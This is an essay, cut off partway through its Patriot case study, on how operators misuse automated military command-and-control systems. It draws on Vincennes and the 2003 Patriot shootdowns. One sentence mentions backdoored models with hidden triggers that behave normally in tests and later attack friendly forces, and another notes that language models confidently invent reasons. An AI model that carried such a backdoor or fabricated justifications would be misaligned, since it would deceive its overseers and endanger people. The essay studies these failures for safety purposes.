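# Unintentional misuse of AI-enabled command-and-control systems, and what training can do about it

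## Command-and-control systems, AI and how operators misuse them

A military command-and-control system consists of the people, software and communications through which commanders understand a situation, decide what to do and direct their forces. Examples include a warship's combat information centre and an army headquarters that picks targets from drone video. Software now carries out many of the steps between a sensor's first reading and the launch of a weapon. In older systems, it follows rules that engineers and officers wrote. Newer systems also use machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples.

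An operator here is anyone who runs one of these systems or acts on its output, from a console crew member to the commander who approves a strike. Operators sometimes misuse the systems while trying to do their jobs properly, for example by accepting a false identification or losing track of which setting the machine is in. Some of these errors have led to friendly fire (a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces), and others have killed civilians. Whether training could have prevented them depends on what the operators misunderstood, so it helps to know first what the machine does and what its designers left to people.

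### From radar echo to missile

Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, is a convenient example because much about it is public. It can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's official fact file, *AEGIS Weapon System*. *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) divides the parts of any combat system into three groups: detect, control and engage. "Control" covers most of the interesting decisions, so a finer division is more useful here: detect, classify, identify, recommend, approve and act.

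Suppose an aircraft flies into range of a destroyer. The radar picks up a series of echoes, and software has to work out which ones come from the same object and join them into a track. Bath defines a track as the combat system's "sum total knowledge of an individual object": where it is, how fast it is moving, what type it is and whose it is. Every later step uses the track, so if the software joins echoes from two aircraft flying close together, the error carries into those steps. Even the speed on the screen is an estimate. Heavy smoothing of the measurements gives steady predictions but lags when the aircraft turns, while light smoothing follows the turn but jitters. Most combat systems smooth the same data differently for different purposes. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), an article from the Navy laboratory that tests Aegis, reports that machine learning is already used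 at this step to speed up radar processing and filter out noise, which helps with small drones.

The next step is classification, which means deciding whether the track is an aircraft, a cruise missile, a ballistic missile, debris, or clutter such as weather. The Pentagon wants AI to do more of this. Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the Pentagon was seeking software to reduce confusion in missile defence.

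Identification means determining whose aircraft it is, mainly through identification friend or foe (IFF), radio equipment that lets an aircraft answer a query and show that it is friendly. Aegis can also apply stored rules, which the Navy calls doctrine. The Navy training text *Fire Control Systems* explains that operators write doctrine statements defining automatic actions for any target that meets certain conditions. One rule might label a track by its location, speed, course and IFF reply. Another can remove a track from the display because it looks like weather, so the crew may never see it. Bath observed in 2020 that combat systems did little to combine intelligence warnings numerically with a ship's own sensor readings, so a crew that had been warned of an attack had to weigh the two in their heads.

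Then the software ranks the threats and proposes a response. According to another training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, the Ship Self-Defense System on the Navy's carriers and amphibious ships has a "recommend engage" display for this, and in automatic mode the same system fires. In a headquarters ashore, the recommendation may come from a decision-support system, software that analyses data and offers classifications, targets or plans that a person may accept or reject. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an example in which AI agents combine intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked target list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. When the target is about to move, the analyst asks again for options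 using only aircraft already overhead, and the software offers a bomb with a larger blast radius and a new estimate of the harm. A person makes each choice, but from a list that the software composed. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported in 2026 that senior US officers also see a key role for AI in the command-and-control system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield.

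How much then remains for a person to approve depends on the setting. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compared Aegis with Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, and found close equivalents:

| Aegis setting | Patriot setting | What the software does | What the operator does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual identification | Manual identification | Shows the track and its data | Labels the track friend, unknown or hostile |
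| Identification doctrine | Automatic identification | Labels the track | Decides whether to engage |
| Auto SM (Standard Missile) | Semiautomatic engagement | Picks out threatening tracks and alerts the crew | Orders the engagement |
| Auto-Special | Automatic engagement | Fires at tracks that meet set conditions | Can halt the engagement |

The whole sequence can take seconds, and the ranking, the choice of weapon and the firing calculation all depend on the label the track received earlier. This makes the sequence tightly coupled, meaning that its parts are so closely connected that one fault spreads before anyone can intervene.

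Bath gives a formula for layers of missile defence that helps show how much protection a human approver adds. If each of N layers stops a given threat with probability P, the chance of stopping all of T threats is [1 − (1 − P)^N]^T. For five threats and P = 0.8, a single layer stops all five about 33% of the time, and three layers do so about 96% of the time. The formula assumes that the layers fail independently, and ships mix missiles, guns and jamming partly to make that assumption more plausible. A person who approves an engagement is also a layer. An officer who calls the aircraft on the radio, or asks a fighter pilot to go and look, has a real chance of catching a false identification, but one who only reads the software's label on the track adds very little.

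None of the settings in the table requires machine learning, so their history may apply only in part to AI. Lessons from the older systems about attention, settings and displays should carry over, because they concern the people at the console. Lessons about tracing a bad output to its cause may not, because an officer can read a doctrine statement to find out why a track got its label, and a trained neural network contains no such statement.

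### Misuse, malice and malfunction

Unintentional misuse means using a system in good faith in a way that its design, current state or reliability does not support. Good faith separates it from malicious use, in which someone sets out to do harm with the system. It also differs from enemy sabotage and from malfunction, where equipment fails to do what its designers intended. Both can happen even when the operator does everything right. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list several forms of sabotage, including corrupted training data, fake sensor signals and hidden triggers that make a model behave normally in tests and attack friendly forces later.

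In practice the categories overlap. An IFF reply is good evidence of a friend, but silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because the aircraft's transponder or the ship's own equipment may be faulty. A 1991 Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote warns crews about faulty IFF and tells them to get other aircraft to the contact. It adds that if time is short they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". If a crew followed this advice and shot down a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, the causes would include both the malfunction and a bad inference that the crew had learned from the manual. It is hard to say how much of that error would be the crew's.

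The standard terms for problems in how people use automation come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. "Use" is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is over-reliance on automation, which leads people to monitor or decide badly. "Disuse" is neglect of automation that would have helped. "Abuse" is the automation of a function by designers and managers without due regard for the effect on human performance, which leaves the operator to do whatever the machine does not cover. Parasuraman and Riley noted that abuse tends to produce misuse and disuse among operators. Training operators may therefore not fix the problem, because the people who most need to change may be the designers.

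Here "misuse" means more than over-reliance. The meaning is closer to that in *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), where misuse happens when people "inadvertently violate critical assumptions" and rely on automation inappropriately. An operator can violate an assumption without trusting the machine too much, for instance by pressing the right button in the wrong mode.

### Four routes to misuse

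Over-reliance is the most familiar way operators misuse these systems. Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. This bias leads to commission errors, where someone acts on a wrong output, and omission errors, where someone fails to act because the system raised no alert. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in.

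A mode error is an action that would be right in one setting, or mode, of a system but is wrong in the current one. An air-defence officer who believes that the system is waiting for orders may leave a doubtful "hostile" label in place while checking it; if the system is actually in automatic engagement mode, it fires. Something similar happened with a Patriot battery in Iraq in 2003. The textbook chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* explains that these errors require both a user who loses track of the mode and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes. Better training might therefore help, and so might a console on which nobody could mistake one mode for another. Operators also need to know how the current mode behaves, as well as which mode it is. The NASA record *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* lists difficulty understanding the current mode's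 behaviour as a separate cause of confusion.

People also use systems in unsuitable conditions. AI systems are prone to brittleness, which means they fail sharply in situations unlike those they were built or trained for. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that AI decision-support systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. For example, a staff might plan against an enemy who fights irregularly using a tool whose training rewarded agreement with existing doctrine, and the tool's output might not look wrong. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make such failures harder to notice because they can present false information confidently and invent reasons for it.

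Finally, an operator can misread the display. In December 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 approaching Cali, in Colombia, typed part of a beacon's code into the flight computer and chose the top entry on the list that came up, which was a beacon at Bogotá, behind the aircraft. The autopilot began to turn towards it, and soon afterwards the aircraft hit a mountain. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) opens with this flight. The display was accurate and the computer did what the crew had asked, but the crew had misunderstood what the order of the list meant. One could also call this over-reliance, and real accidents often fit more than one of the four descriptions.

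### When operators reject a good output

The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting or discounting an automated output that should be followed. It is close to what Parasuraman and Riley called disuse, which they traced largely to false alarms. When real threats are rare, even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms. If an alarm catches 99% of hostile contacts and goes off for only 1% of harmless ones, and one contact in a thousand is hostile, then a thousand contacts produce about one true alarm and ten false ones. A crew that learns from experience to discount this alarm has understood its record correctly, but will eventually ignore a true one.

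Dzindolet and colleagues found both over-reliance and under-reliance on a computer aid in nearly the same task. Students viewed about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army base, for three-quarters of a second each, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. In one experiment, students saw the aid's answer before giving their own. They erred on 27% of the slides the aid got wrong and 13% of those it got right, which the researchers interpreted as over-reliance. In other experiments, students saw the aid's answer only after committing to their own. At the end, the researchers offered cafeteria coupons for correct answers on ten random slides and let each student choose whether their own answers or the aid's would count. Even among students who had learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own answers.

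The comparison is imperfect because one experiment measured errors slide by slide, while the others measured a single choice about who should do the job. Students playing for coupons may also behave differently from a missile crew. Still, the comparison suggests that much depends on when a display shows its answer, and that a warning against trusting the machine could easily push people from relying on it too much to relying on it too little.

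Operators need calibrated trust, meaning reliance that rises and falls with the system's actual accuracy. Lee and See add two refinements that suit command-and-control systems well. Trust has good resolution when it changes appreciably as the system's capability changes, and high specificity when it attaches to particular functions and modes instead of the whole system. A radar operator may have strong reason to trust a track's position but little reason to trust its "hostile" label, though both appear on the same screen.

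### Watching a machine that usually works

In the more automatic settings of Aegis and Patriot, the operator's job is supervisory control, which means watching the machine act and stepping in when needed. This can be the right arrangement. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. They watch and remain responsible, but keep their hands off the stick because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can and manual correction makes a crash more likely.

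People are bad at monitoring. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) drew on vigilance experiments going back to 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

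Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about chemical plants and power stations. Her main argument concerns what happens when an operator who has been monitoring an automated system has to take over. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be the hard part. Meanwhile, the operator's skill fades from lack of use. After months of monitoring, an experienced operator may in effect have become inexperienced, and has to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than average. Bainbridge also noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over suddenly has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

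Bainbridge also saw a problem with asking people to check a computer's decisions. If the computer is used because it weighs more factors faster than a person can, nobody can verify its work in real time, and the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This seems to apply more strongly to an AI that has combined thousands of reports into a target list than to the controllers she had in mind.

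Much of Bainbridge's argument transfers from a power station to a warship, but her remedies transfer less well. Operators can often shut down a plant while they think, but an air-defence crew facing a possible inbound missile has no such option, and holding fire may also lead to deaths. For failures too fast for thought, Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response. Where there was a little more time, she recommended manual responses that operators had practised on realistic simulators until they no longer had to think about them. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Organisations seldom budget that way, since one reason to automate is to spend less on skilled people.

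### Three things called training

Officials who promise "more training" after an accident may mean any of three things, and each suits different errors.

Training on a specific system teaches operators its console's modes, the meaning of each symbol and the known faults. Testers tell the fleet about limitations they find in Aegis, for example, so that operators can work around them, according to the engineer whom Watermolen interviewed. This training is the obvious defence against mode errors and misread displays, but every software update makes some of what a crew has learned obsolete. The problem may be worse with a machine-learning model, because retraining can change its behaviour while the console looks the same.

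Team practice addresses how several people share a decision. Identifying a single track on an Aegis ship involves several qualified sailors, as Kahn and colleagues describe. Each may know the console perfectly and still pass on a wrong reading or assume that someone else has checked it. A manual can't prevent these errors, so crews have to rehearse together, under time pressure, with a supervisor who feeds them contradictory information. One of Aegis's nine main elements is a combat training system.

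General education about AI covers what such systems have in common. Learned models fail on unfamiliar data, a confidence score is not a guarantee, and people tend to accept what a machine proposes. General education also reaches people who get no console instruction, such as the commander who never touches the software but acts on its target list. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want commanders and technical staff to learn about these failures along with operators. But a general course cannot teach anyone to recognize which mode their own system is in. Bainbridge also doubted that people understand or remember much of what they learn in a classroom without practical exercises. If she was right, a lecture on automation bias may do little to help a crew on duty.

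All three kinds are limited because an instructor cannot simulate faults that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge proposed that operators practise solving problems with whatever information they had, instead of memorising a response to each known fault. She found it ironic that employers trained operators to follow instructions and then put them in the control room to use their intelligence.

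## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, fired two missiles at what its crew took for an attacking F-14 fighter. The aircraft was an Iran Air Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and all 290 people aboard died. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the radar tracks, the IFF replies and many of the operators' button presses. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators could therefore compare these records, second by second, with what the crew remembered seeing. They reported the results in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report.

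### Seven minutes

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. A year earlier, during the Iran–Iraq war, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the American frigate *Stark* by mistake, and Washington had since told captains they could fire without waiting to be shot at. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian aircraft shared. The crew also had intelligence warnings of trouble around the 4 July weekend.

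Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late, about four minutes after *Vincennes* had opened fire on the boats. The ship's radar picked it up at 47 nautical miles. The airliner's transponder was sending code 6760 in Mode III, the IFF mode that airliners use, though military aircraft can use it too. An operator labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy". A sailor looked for the flight in the airline timetable and missed it. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, attributes this partly to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the late departure.

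About three minutes into the flight, the ship's identification supervisor saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14. The reply had almost certainly come from another aircraft. The main Aegis computer never attached a Mode II reply to the airliner, and a colleague who queried the airliner again got only Mode III. The supervisor's IFF readout accepted replies only from a chosen area, which did not follow the track he had selected. For almost 90 seconds, that area stayed over Bandar Abbas while the airliner flew towards the ship. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so a military aircraft parked at the airport could have answered. The supervisor's mistake was close to a mode error, in which an operator misjudges the state a system is in.

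Another crew member then tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen. At about this point Captain Will Rogers, the commanding officer, first heard of a possible air threat. He decided to fire roughly three minutes and 40 seconds later. Just over seven minutes passed between the first radar detection and that decision, though some accounts give four minutes for the whole episode.

Rogers focused much of his attention on the gunboats. The forward gun jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring its other gun round, throwing books and loose equipment off the consoles. His air-warfare adviser told the task force commander that *Vincennes* would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. One officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

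The radio warnings went out on distress frequencies, which the airline pilot was probably not monitoring because he was busy climbing and talking to air traffic control. Even if he had heard them, he might not have realised they were meant for him. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, the Navy later reported that only one warning, which the frigate *Sides* sent 40 seconds before the launch, clearly identified the aircraft it was meant for.

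Rogers held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it. At around 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the others, began to announce that the aircraft was descending. He repeated this whenever the internal voice circuit was free. The ship launched its missiles when the Airbus was 10 miles away. They hit it at 8 miles, while it was at 13,500 feet and still climbing.

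| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported or recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFF | Mode III only | A Mode II reply, taken to mean an F-14 |
| Altitude at 15 miles | 11,000 feet, climbing | 7,700 feet, in one operator's memory |
| Altitude near launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed near launch | 385 knots | 445 knots |

The investigators traced one of these figures, 7,800 feet, to the Airbus's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit. At least one crew member's memory of the descent therefore came partly from the wreckage falling.

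### What Aegis got right

The first public account repeated the crew's version. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the aircraft had been outside its normal air corridor and diving at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared those statements with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all of them.

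The data tapes show that Aegis had the airliner's position, speed, climb and civilian code right. The Fogarty report concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. Confusion about the system's role has persisted, however. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, writes that Aegis misidentified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted it too much to object, an account the tapes rule out.

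Aegis supplied measurements that fitted an airliner but left the identification to people. Crowe pointed out in his endorsement of the report that no one had ever claimed that Aegis could tell one type of aircraft from another. The crew misidentified the aircraft themselves, rather than overruling a correct identification by Aegis, and then put their answer on the large screen beside the radar data.

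Automation bias therefore poorly describes what happened aboard *Vincennes*. The air-warfare adviser trusted his colleagues over his own console, which showed the aircraft climbing. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told the investigators. The people between the radar and the firing key were not independent checks, because most relied on what the same few colleagues said.

The clearer signs of over-reliance on Aegis come from people who were not aboard. The task force commander had no live data link to check the report of an F-14, and he agreed to the engagement partly because he trusted Aegis. Commander David Carlson of the *Sides*, 18 miles away, did have a link and saw nearly the same information as Rogers. He judged the contact harmless because it was climbing, fairly slow and giving off no radar signals, and because F-14s had no history of attacking ships. Carlson told the U.S. Naval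 Institute that when he heard Rogers announce he would shoot, he reasoned that a cruiser with Aegis and an intelligence team must know something he did not. He kept his assessment to himself. Operators on his own ship had recognised the airliner's code, but he learned this only after the launch.

The case is therefore limited as evidence about AI. A learned classifier that identified the aircraft type would take over a judgement that Aegis left to people, and the *Vincennes* case does not show how the crew would have treated a wrong classification. It is better evidence about displays, expectations and trust at a distance.

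### Altitude and track numbers

The crew's main shared picture came from four large screens, each 42 inches square. They showed a flat map with each track's position, course, speed and label, but they could not show live altitude. To see altitude, an operator had to select the track and read a number on a small console display. Nothing indicated whether the number was rising or falling, so the operator had to remember or write down an earlier reading and subtract.

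At 16 miles, for instance, Flight 655 was at 11,230 feet, and about 20 seconds later, at 14 miles, it was at 12,000 feet. An operator who glanced once, between gun reports, could not tell from a single reading whether the aircraft was climbing or diving.

Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had foreseen this in the 1970s. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system, and he pressed for a display of how fast altitude was changing. According to *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article that traces military accidents to the way contractors develop software, he ended up screaming at his boss and still lost the argument. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the software specification in one meeting of a few hours, which left little time to work out what a crew in combat would need.

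The missing indicator also made it easier to confuse range with altitude. The investigators thought the coordinator might have called out ranges that others heard as altitudes, or might have swapped the two numbers himself. At 12 miles the aircraft was at 12,370 feet, so a falling range of "twelve, eleven, ten" could be mistaken for a descent in thousands of feet. An arrow beside the altitude would probably have exposed the mistake.

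The second possible display problem involves the track number. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, reconstructed it from interviews with Rogers and the published data. *Vincennes* first called the airliner track 4474. The *Sides* reported the same aircraft over the data link, eventually as 4131. Aegis matched both numbers to one aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting the operators. A destroyer in the Gulf of Oman then happened to assign 4474 to a descending American A-6 attack jet, and a British ship brought that track into the link that *Vincennes* was using.

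According to Rogers, he asked, "What is 4474 doing?" as the airliner neared 20 miles. By his account, someone typed in the airliner's old track number and correctly reported an aircraft descending from 12,000 feet at high speed, but this was a different aircraft, more than 100 miles away.

The tapes confirm part of this account. At about the right time, an operator at one console called up track 4474 for five seconds, when it was an aircraft 110 miles off, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. That speed is almost the same as the 445 knots that the crew reported, whereas Flight 655 had not exceeded 385. The captain's question and the answer to it are the least certain part, because they rest on the recollection of a man with a strong interest in the explanation. The timing also fits poorly, because the investigators found that the altitudes passed to Rogers were correct until a range of about 15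 miles. One wrong lookup also doesn't explain why the coordinator kept reporting a descent.

Cox presents the mix-up as established fact, but the evidence is not that strong. The Fogarty report says that no track crossover occurred, on the grounds that two aircraft never shared the number 4131. That does not rule out a mix-up caused by the reuse of 4474. Even if the reuse misled nobody that day, a system that changes an aircraft's track number during an engagement without alerting operators makes this kind of error more likely.

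### Stress, overload and inexperience

Fogarty's team could not reconcile the tapes with the testimony, so it called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect a particular event unconsciously distort what they see until it fits. On this view, the coordinator was sure after the Mode II report that he was watching an F-14 attack, and he read a climbing aircraft as a diving one. Gunfire, the lurching ship, flickering screens, and a man who by the end was reportedly yelling all made this more likely.

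The crew's mistakes about type, altitude and speed all suggested an attack. This is some evidence for scenario fulfillment, since random errors should vary in direction. But if the crew had confused the airliner with the A-6, they would also have seen readings of a fast, descending aircraft. Dotterway concluded that stress mattered less than the investigators had thought, and that the failure to tell two aircraft apart mattered more. Scenario fulfillment is also hard to test after the fact, because it can explain almost any mistake that matches what someone expected.

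Overload is an explanation that relies less on psychology. Rogers kept his own display on the gunboats and relied on spoken reports about the air. His adviser had to assess the aircraft while also acting as radio talker for both battles. So many people had joined the internal voice circuit that its quality suffered and operators had to switch between two channels. The remark "possible COMAIR" was one of many made under these conditions.

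Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him as an adviser, and a less experienced officer who had not finished qualifying became the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator. The petty officer saw the new coordinator as a weak leader and began to lead in his place, so the reorganisation removed a check on the reports reaching the adviser. *Machine Failing* also cites a *Newsweek* report that the tactical officer disliked computers and used his screen for sticky notes.

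These explanations are more compatible than their advocates suggest. The IFF readout's fixed listening area best explains why the crew identified the airliner as an F-14. Expectation helps explain why they kept that identification, and overload helps explain why so few people checked it. The cause of the reported descent is the least certain, and a number mix-up, the A-6 and scenario fulfillment are all still possible explanations.

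Some of the pressure also came from the ship's own actions. *Vincennes* had entered Iranian waters in pursuit of the boats, and according to the U.S. Naval Institute, the boats turned towards it only after Rogers had received permission to fire. Carlson thought the cruiser should not have been chasing them. Rogers would have had more attention for the aircraft if he had stayed out of the gunfight.

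### Whether better training would have been enough

The Navy gave *Vincennes* its highest readiness ratings, and the Fogarty report found the ship's crew adequately trained. The crew had practised against missiles, fast boats and attacking aircraft, and in one exercise in the Philippines had to pick out threats among ordinary air traffic. But the ship deployed at a few days' notice and missed two exercises that normally prepared crews for the Gulf. The briefing on arrival covered airliners in general but not specific routes or schedules.

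Experience in the Gulf may also have led crews to assume that any aircraft worth challenging was military. In the month before the shootdown, American ships there challenged 150 contacts by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were airliners. Yet more than a thousand commercial flights crossed the region each week.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, had already found the Navy's tests of Aegis too easy. According to *Machine Failing*, the GAO reported that threats on the test range came from a predictable area and that other aircraft left shortly before a test began. Crews could work out roughly the timing, direction and type of an attack. The GAO published this three weeks after the shootdown but had finished its interviews in March, so hindsight is unlikely to have shaped the criticism. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) summarises its September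 testimony to Congress that tests of six weapon systems had simulated combat stress poorly because the personnel knew the range. In 1983, the GAO had warned that the Aegis cruiser would deploy before tests had fully proven it in representative combat conditions.

These were mainly tests of equipment, but they also gave crews practice. However, a crew that knows an attack is coming gets little practice at deciding whether there is one. Fogarty seems to have seen this gap, since he recommended mixing the simulated attackers with target drones that flew like airliners and used civilian codes.

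Training of that kind might well have saved Flight 655. Officers could have practised checking a report of a descent against their own consoles, which took only a glance. Senior commanders disagreed about how much to expect of them. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, censured the adviser for failing to check. Crowe thought it impossible to verify every report during combat, and the Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn. Crowe also doubted that correct information would have changed the outcome, because even without the F-14 label the aircraft would have been an unidentified contact, assumed hostile, that was closing on the ship and ignoring warnings. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. His view seems more plausible, because Rogers had already held fire once on incomplete evidence, and the investigators called altitude one of the most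 useful signs of harmless intent.

*Machine Failing* argues that even the best-trained crew could have struggled with Aegis data in combat. The *Sides* is a partial counterexample, since Carlson read nearly the same data correctly, but his ship was not under fire and nobody was telling him that the aircraft was diving. The IFF error is the clearest case for comparing training with redesign, because either could have prevented it. Fogarty recommended that the Navy review how it taught operators to use the readout and look into making the listening area follow the selected track automatically. Only the redesign would have helped an operator who knew the rule but forgot it during the gunfight.

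## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed all three people aboard. The software reported enemy missiles that did not exist, and the soldiers who could have stopped the launches had learned to trust its reports. Aboard *Vincennes*, by contrast, the crew misidentified the aircraft even though the computer had good data.

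### An automatic mode designed for nuclear war

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van. In 2003, a crew of two ran each engagement from the van. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so it will shoot if the crew does nothing, whether from doubt or distraction.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) reports that an engineer at the main contractor told him the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, the first operational US defence against ballistic missiles, deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once someone gave Safeguard permission to start, the computer controlled the battle. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, thinks that was a reasonable choice for a weapon meant to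 meet the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and many tracks are ambiguous. Its automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement short of stopping it.

Studies that Hawley worked on before Patriot entered service in 1984 suggested that its automatic mode was too brittle to use against aircraft, and the Army's first guidance was not to use it. Crews switched to automatic in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to manage each step of the engagement. Kahn and colleagues found that by 2002, automatic engagement was the default in official Army guidance.

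Patriot's apparent success in 1991 did much to bring about that change, but the real success was probably much smaller than the Army believed. The Army first claimed that Patriot had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds. According to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003), the Army later cut the figure to 79% over Saudi Arabia and 40% over Israel, while the General Accounting Office put it at 9% and the Israeli military at 2%. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) was still reviewing the technical dispute eight years after the war. But even a perfect record against Scuds would have been weak evidence that Patriot could tell a friendly jet from a missile. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near-misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, also in automatic mode.

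In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud, which hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* recounts that Army investigators traced the failure to a timing error that made the tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect operators to run the computer for long periods without restarting it.

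### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Tornado appeared on their display as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. The crew queried it by IFF (identification friend or foe), got no reply and fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet.

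The label determined whether the crew could shoot. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot units in Iraq were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, but they had no assigned role against aircraft. The British board of inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004).

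The software identified missiles by their flight profile and other signs, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a jet descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado's IFF equipment also had a fault. The most likely cause was a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked the equipment before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The battery could send encrypted queries but had not loaded the codes for the simpler Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. The board considered the missing codes a contributory factor. But if the Tornado's equipment had lost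 power, it might not have responded in Mode 1 either.

The battery was also still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The British summary calls this "autonomous" operation, which here refers to being cut off from other units, not to automatic mode. In the British account, the crew launched the missile. Kahn and colleagues also write that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement.

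On that evidence, shooting down the Tornado was a commission error. The crew seem to have treated the label as established fact, when it was a guess from a loose profile. The lack of a reply to the IFF query may have made them too confident. The software had already used the missing reply to classify the track, so a crew that took it as confirmation was counting the same evidence twice.

Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The British board put it at about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the board had British and American witness statements and is probably the better source. It concluded that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft. A minute might also have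 been enough to ask the neighbouring battery what else was in the air, though it is hard for people to wait when they believe a missile is coming at them.

The board called the crew "fully trained", but their training had focused on generic threats, with less attention to threats specific to Iraq or to recognising false alarms. They had also learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Machine Failing* cites evidence that tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and that the Army had neither corrected the fault nor included it in operator training. This is the strongest argument for training in this case, because the Army knew about the fault and could have taught operators about it with little effort.

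Other fixes would have relied less on the crew's judgement. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The board also noted that the return route was planned without regard to where the Patriot batteries were.

### The F/A-18

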